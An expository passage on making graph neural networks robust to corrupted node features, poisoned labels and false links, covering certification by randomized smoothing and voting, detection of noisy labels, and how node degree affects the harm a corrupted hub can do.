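A certificate proves that no corruption within a stated budget can change a prediction. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) certifies predictions against an attacker who controls all the features of a few nodes, as when someone takes over a hub's account. The method makes thousands of copies of the graph. In each copy, it deletes each link with one fixed probability and hides each node's features with another. The model classifies the target node in every copy, and the most common class becomes the prediction.

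In one setting, the method deletes 31% of links and hides the features of 79.4% of nodes. A neighbour's features reach the target only if the link survives and the features stay visible, which happens in 0.69 × 0.206, or 14%, of the copies. The proof assumes the worst case, in which the attacker decides the prediction in every copy where the features arrive. The attacker can then move 14% of the votes from the leading class to the runner-up, so the prediction is safe if its lead is more than 28 percentage points. If the attacker controls two neighbours, the features of at least one arrive in 26% of the copies, and the lead must exceed 53 points. If the attacker controls five, no lead is large enough for the proof to guarantee the prediction.

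The proof does not depend on how much weight a message would have had, so a corrupted hub is hardly more dangerous to a single neighbour than a corrupted ordinary node. The only difference is that a hub may share other neighbours with the target and so reach it along several paths. With three shared neighbours, the chance that a message from the hub reaches the target rises from 14% to 20%. Because each prediction has its own guarantee, the guarantees hold for all 100 of a hub's neighbours at once.

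A target with two links receives no features from its direct neighbours in 74% of the copies, while a target with 100 links receives some in practically all of them. Low-degree nodes are therefore likely to have narrower leads and weaker guarantees, although they are the nodes a corrupted hub threatens most.

Scholten and colleagues suggest, as future work, hiding central nodes more often than others. According to the formula, if the method hid a hub's features in 95% of the copies, the hub's message would arrive in only 3.5%. A lead of seven points would then be enough to withstand an attacker who controls the hub. The neighbours would lose most of the information they get from the hub, but the hub's own prediction would suffer little.

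Accuracy on Cora ML stayed at about 80%. Thinning out the graph strengthened the guarantees against attackers two links away, whereas the soft medoid needs a denser graph. Attention networks had the best balance between accuracy and guarantees. Scholten and colleagues suspect that the GCN's normalisation by degree works poorly with randomly deleted links. But in Geisler and colleagues' tests, where the attacker changes links instead of features, the attention network scored lower than the GCN. These certificates also do not cover false links that the defender doesn't know about.

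### Certificates against wrong labels

Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, use a different kind of vote. They divide the labels into groups according to the nodes' features, train a separate GNN on each group, and predict the class with the most votes. A wrong label can affect only the GNN trained on its group, so it can change only one vote. If 60 of 80 GNNs predict one class and 15 predict the next most popular, 22 wrong labels cannot change the outcome.

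This limits the influence of a hub's label in a way that no weighting does. A mislabelled hub may ruin the GNN that learns from it, but it can change only one vote out of 80, the same as the label of a node with a single link. The same method works for links, with each false link affecting only one GNN. It does not protect against altered features, because every GNN uses all the features and the proof assumes that they are correct.

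Dividing the labels lowers accuracy because graphs have few of them. With 80 groups on Cora ML, the vote was right for only about 40% of nodes, compared with 78.8% for a single GCN trained on all the labels. Gosch and colleagues restored accuracy to around 80% by having each group generate its own extra labels, first through label propagation and then from its GNN's most confident predictions. Accuracy was about 76% when they divided the links instead, and 67% when they divided both. The extra labels and links rely on homophily, so the method is weaker on heterophilic graphs.

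Voting certificates can be pessimistic, since a prediction without a guarantee may still be safe. Sabanayagam and colleagues calculate the exact worst case for very wide networks. Training such a network is mathematically equivalent to training a support vector machine, whose prediction for a node t is the sign of

Σᵢ yᵢ αᵢ Qₜᵢ,

where yᵢ is the label of node i (+1 or −1), αᵢ is a coefficient between 0 and a fixed limit C, and Qₜᵢ measures how similarly training affects nodes t and i. The attacker chooses the labels, and training then chooses the coefficients. Sabanayagam and colleagues replaced the training step with the equations that its solution must satisfy, which turned the whole problem into one that a standard solver can handle without approximation.

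In the formula, Qₜᵢ grows with the square root of the degree of i for a one-layer linear GCN with symmetric normalisation, so the limit C on a label's coefficient restricts a hub's label less tightly than an ordinary node's. In the network of 34 karate club members, one flipped label cut a GCN's accuracy by 50%, while a version without ReLU was considerably more robust. The main obstacle is that the method handles at most 100 to 200 training labels, according to Gosch and colleagues.

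### Finding the wrong labels

Correcting a label prevents every wrong prediction that the label would have caused. A mislabelled hub should also be easier to notice than a mislabelled low-degree node, because it has more neighbours, including more labelled ones, that can provide evidence against its label.

*GraphCleaner* (Li, Xiong and Hooi, 2023) trains a detector on this kind of disagreement. It first estimates which classes people tend to confuse, using cases where a GNN confidently predicted a different class from the label. It then flips half of the validation labels in the same pattern and trains a small classifier to recognise the flipped ones. The classifier's inputs measure how well a node's label agrees with the GNN's prediction for it, with its neighbours' labels and with the predictions for its neighbours.

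The detector found errors in the standard benchmarks, such as a PubMed paper on children with insulin-dependent diabetes that was labelled type 2 instead of type 1. At least 6.91% of PubMed's labels were wrong or ambiguous, and removing those papers raised accuracy from 86.71% to 89.11%. Part of that gain may come from an easier test, since ambiguous papers are hard to classify. Every PubMed result that treats the original labels as correct includes these errors.

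Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Peer-Informed Label Consistency for Robust Graph Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, also look for disagreement, both with a node's neighbours and with nodes that have similar features. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Noise for Robust GNNs via Influence Contradiction*, score a labelled node i by how much influence reaches it from nodes with other labels:

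ICSᵢ = Σ_{j ≠ yᵢ} (1/|Cⱼ|) Σ_{k in Cⱼ} Tₖᵢ.

Here Cⱼ is the set of nodes labelled j, and Tₖᵢ is the influence between k and i over random walks of all lengths, with symmetric normalisation. Ju and colleagues average this score with a second one, computed on a graph that links nodes with similar representations. A high score suggests a wrong label.

The score adds up conflicting influence without dividing by the total, which could count against hubs. Suppose that only direct links count, all neighbours are labelled and have four links each, and the classes are of equal size. A correctly labelled hub with 100 links, 30 of them to nodes with other labels, collects 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 units of conflicting influence. A mislabelled node with four links, all to nodes that contradict it, collects only 4 × 0.25 = 1, so the correct hub looks more suspicious. The second score may offset this, but dividing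 by the total influence on each node would be a simple safeguard.

In *A Label Noise Robust Algorithm for Graph Data using Neighborhood Label Distribution*, Kumar and Hemachandra (2026) prove that the common kinds of random label noise make the mix of labels around each node more even on average, which raises its entropy, a measure of disorder. Their method, LENS, therefore removes a node from each neighbour's surroundings and checks whether the entropy falls. If a neighbour's surroundings contain three labels A and one B, removing the B lowers the entropy from 0.56 to zero, so the B is suspect. One version of LENS flags a node's label when removing the node lowers the entropy around more than half of its neighbours.

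A hub gets 100 such verdicts and a node with two links gets two. If each verdict were right 80% of the time and independent of the others, LENS would catch 64% of the wrong labels on nodes with two links and almost all of those on hubs. But in the star with 99 leaves, it would never flag a mislabelled hub, because each leaf has only one neighbour and the entropy around it is therefore zero with or without the hub.

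Kumar and Hemachandra also bound how far the entropy around a node can deviate from its expected value, and the bound tightens as the degree grows. With seven classes and 95% confidence, the bound is informative only for nodes with at least nine links, because with fewer links it is no smaller than the largest possible entropy.

On Cora with 40% uniform noise, the voting version of LENS flagged 1,080 labels, of which 867 were wrong, and missed another 183 wrong labels. The false alarms were mostly nodes whose neighbours belonged to other classes. A hub can be such a node, for example a statistics handbook cited in many fields. To limit false alarms, LENS treats a flagged label as wrong only if the entropy around the node is low.

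### What to do with a suspect label, and what it costs

Dropping a suspect node loses its features as a training example, so several methods correct the label instead. Ju and colleagues blend the given label with the predictions for nearby nodes, and give the label less weight the more suspicious it looks. With 20% uniform noise, this method reached 80.9% accuracy on Cora, compared with 70.3% for a plain GCN. *Resurrecting Label Propagation for Graphs with Heterophily and Label Noise* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses label propagation to correct labels. Where linked nodes share a class, spreading the labels smooths out errors, and in some tests with 60% noise label propagation did better than any of the GNN methods. For heterophilic graphs, the method first builds a new graph in which linked nodes are more alike. It needs some labels known to be correct.

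Methods designed for noisy labels can lower accuracy when label errors do little damage. In Kumar and Hemachandra's tests on Cora with 10% uniform noise, a plain GCN reached 86.1%, while five such methods reached between 79.0% and 83.9%. At 20% noise, one of them, NRGNN, was 3.2 points worse than the plain GCN, but in Ju and colleagues' tests at the same noise level, it was almost ten points better. The plain GCN was 15 points more accurate in Kumar and Hemachandra's tests than in Ju and colleagues' tests, probably because it had more labels to learn from, and having many labels already dilutes the effect of the errors.

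### Which labels to check first

The expected benefit of checking a label by hand is the chance that it is wrong times the harm it does if wrong. Detectors estimate the chance, and a node's degree or influence gives a rough idea of the harm. On Cora ML, flipping labels among the fifth of training nodes with the highest degrees did about 1.6 times as much damage as flipping labels at random. At 40% noise, 80% of the labels that LENS flagged were wrong, so checking them would find twice as many errors as checking the same number at random. If the two advantages were independent, checking flagged labels on high-degree nodes first would prevent about three times as much damage per check as checking at random.

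In *Mitigating Label Noise on Graphs via Topological Sample Selection*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2024) measured how often random walks between nodes with different labels pass through a given node. Across 50 random subsets of a graph with 30% label noise, a GNN was worse at identifying correct labels in subsets where this centrality was higher (correlation −0.93). Automatic checks are therefore least reliable for nodes between classes, including hubs cited across many fields, and a person's judgement may be most useful there. Wu and colleagues instead use the measure to train a network on the least central nodes first and add the more central ones later.

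Franci and colleagues tested checking the most influential labels first in label propagation and got good results, but only on errors they had placed using the same influence ranking. A fairer test for a GNN would place errors at random, fix the number of labels that can be checked, and compare accuracy after checking them in order of degree, how likely each label seems to be wrong, and the two combined.

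### Does reducing degree bias make a model more robust?

Methods that help low-degree nodes can either limit or increase the damage a corrupted hub does. RawlsGCN, by Kang and colleagues, rescales the link weights until the weights leaving each node add up to one, as do those arriving. Every node then has the same influence score, whatever its degree. In the star, the hub's weight at each leaf would fall from 50% under mean normalisation to 1%, and its influence score from 49.5 to 1. The hub's label would also lose its extra influence on the model's parameters. Each leaf would take 99% of its input from its own features, so a corrupted hub could do little harm, though a correct one would also be of little help.

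Another approach gives low-degree nodes more neighbours. This dilutes the influence of any single corrupted neighbour, but the new links may also carry false information to nodes that it did not reach before. More neighbours alone seem to bring little robustness, since diffusion raised the GCN's score only from 1.84 to 1.98 in Geisler and colleagues' results. Combining diffusion with a soft medoid raised it to 4.31, with no loss of accuracy compared with the GCN.
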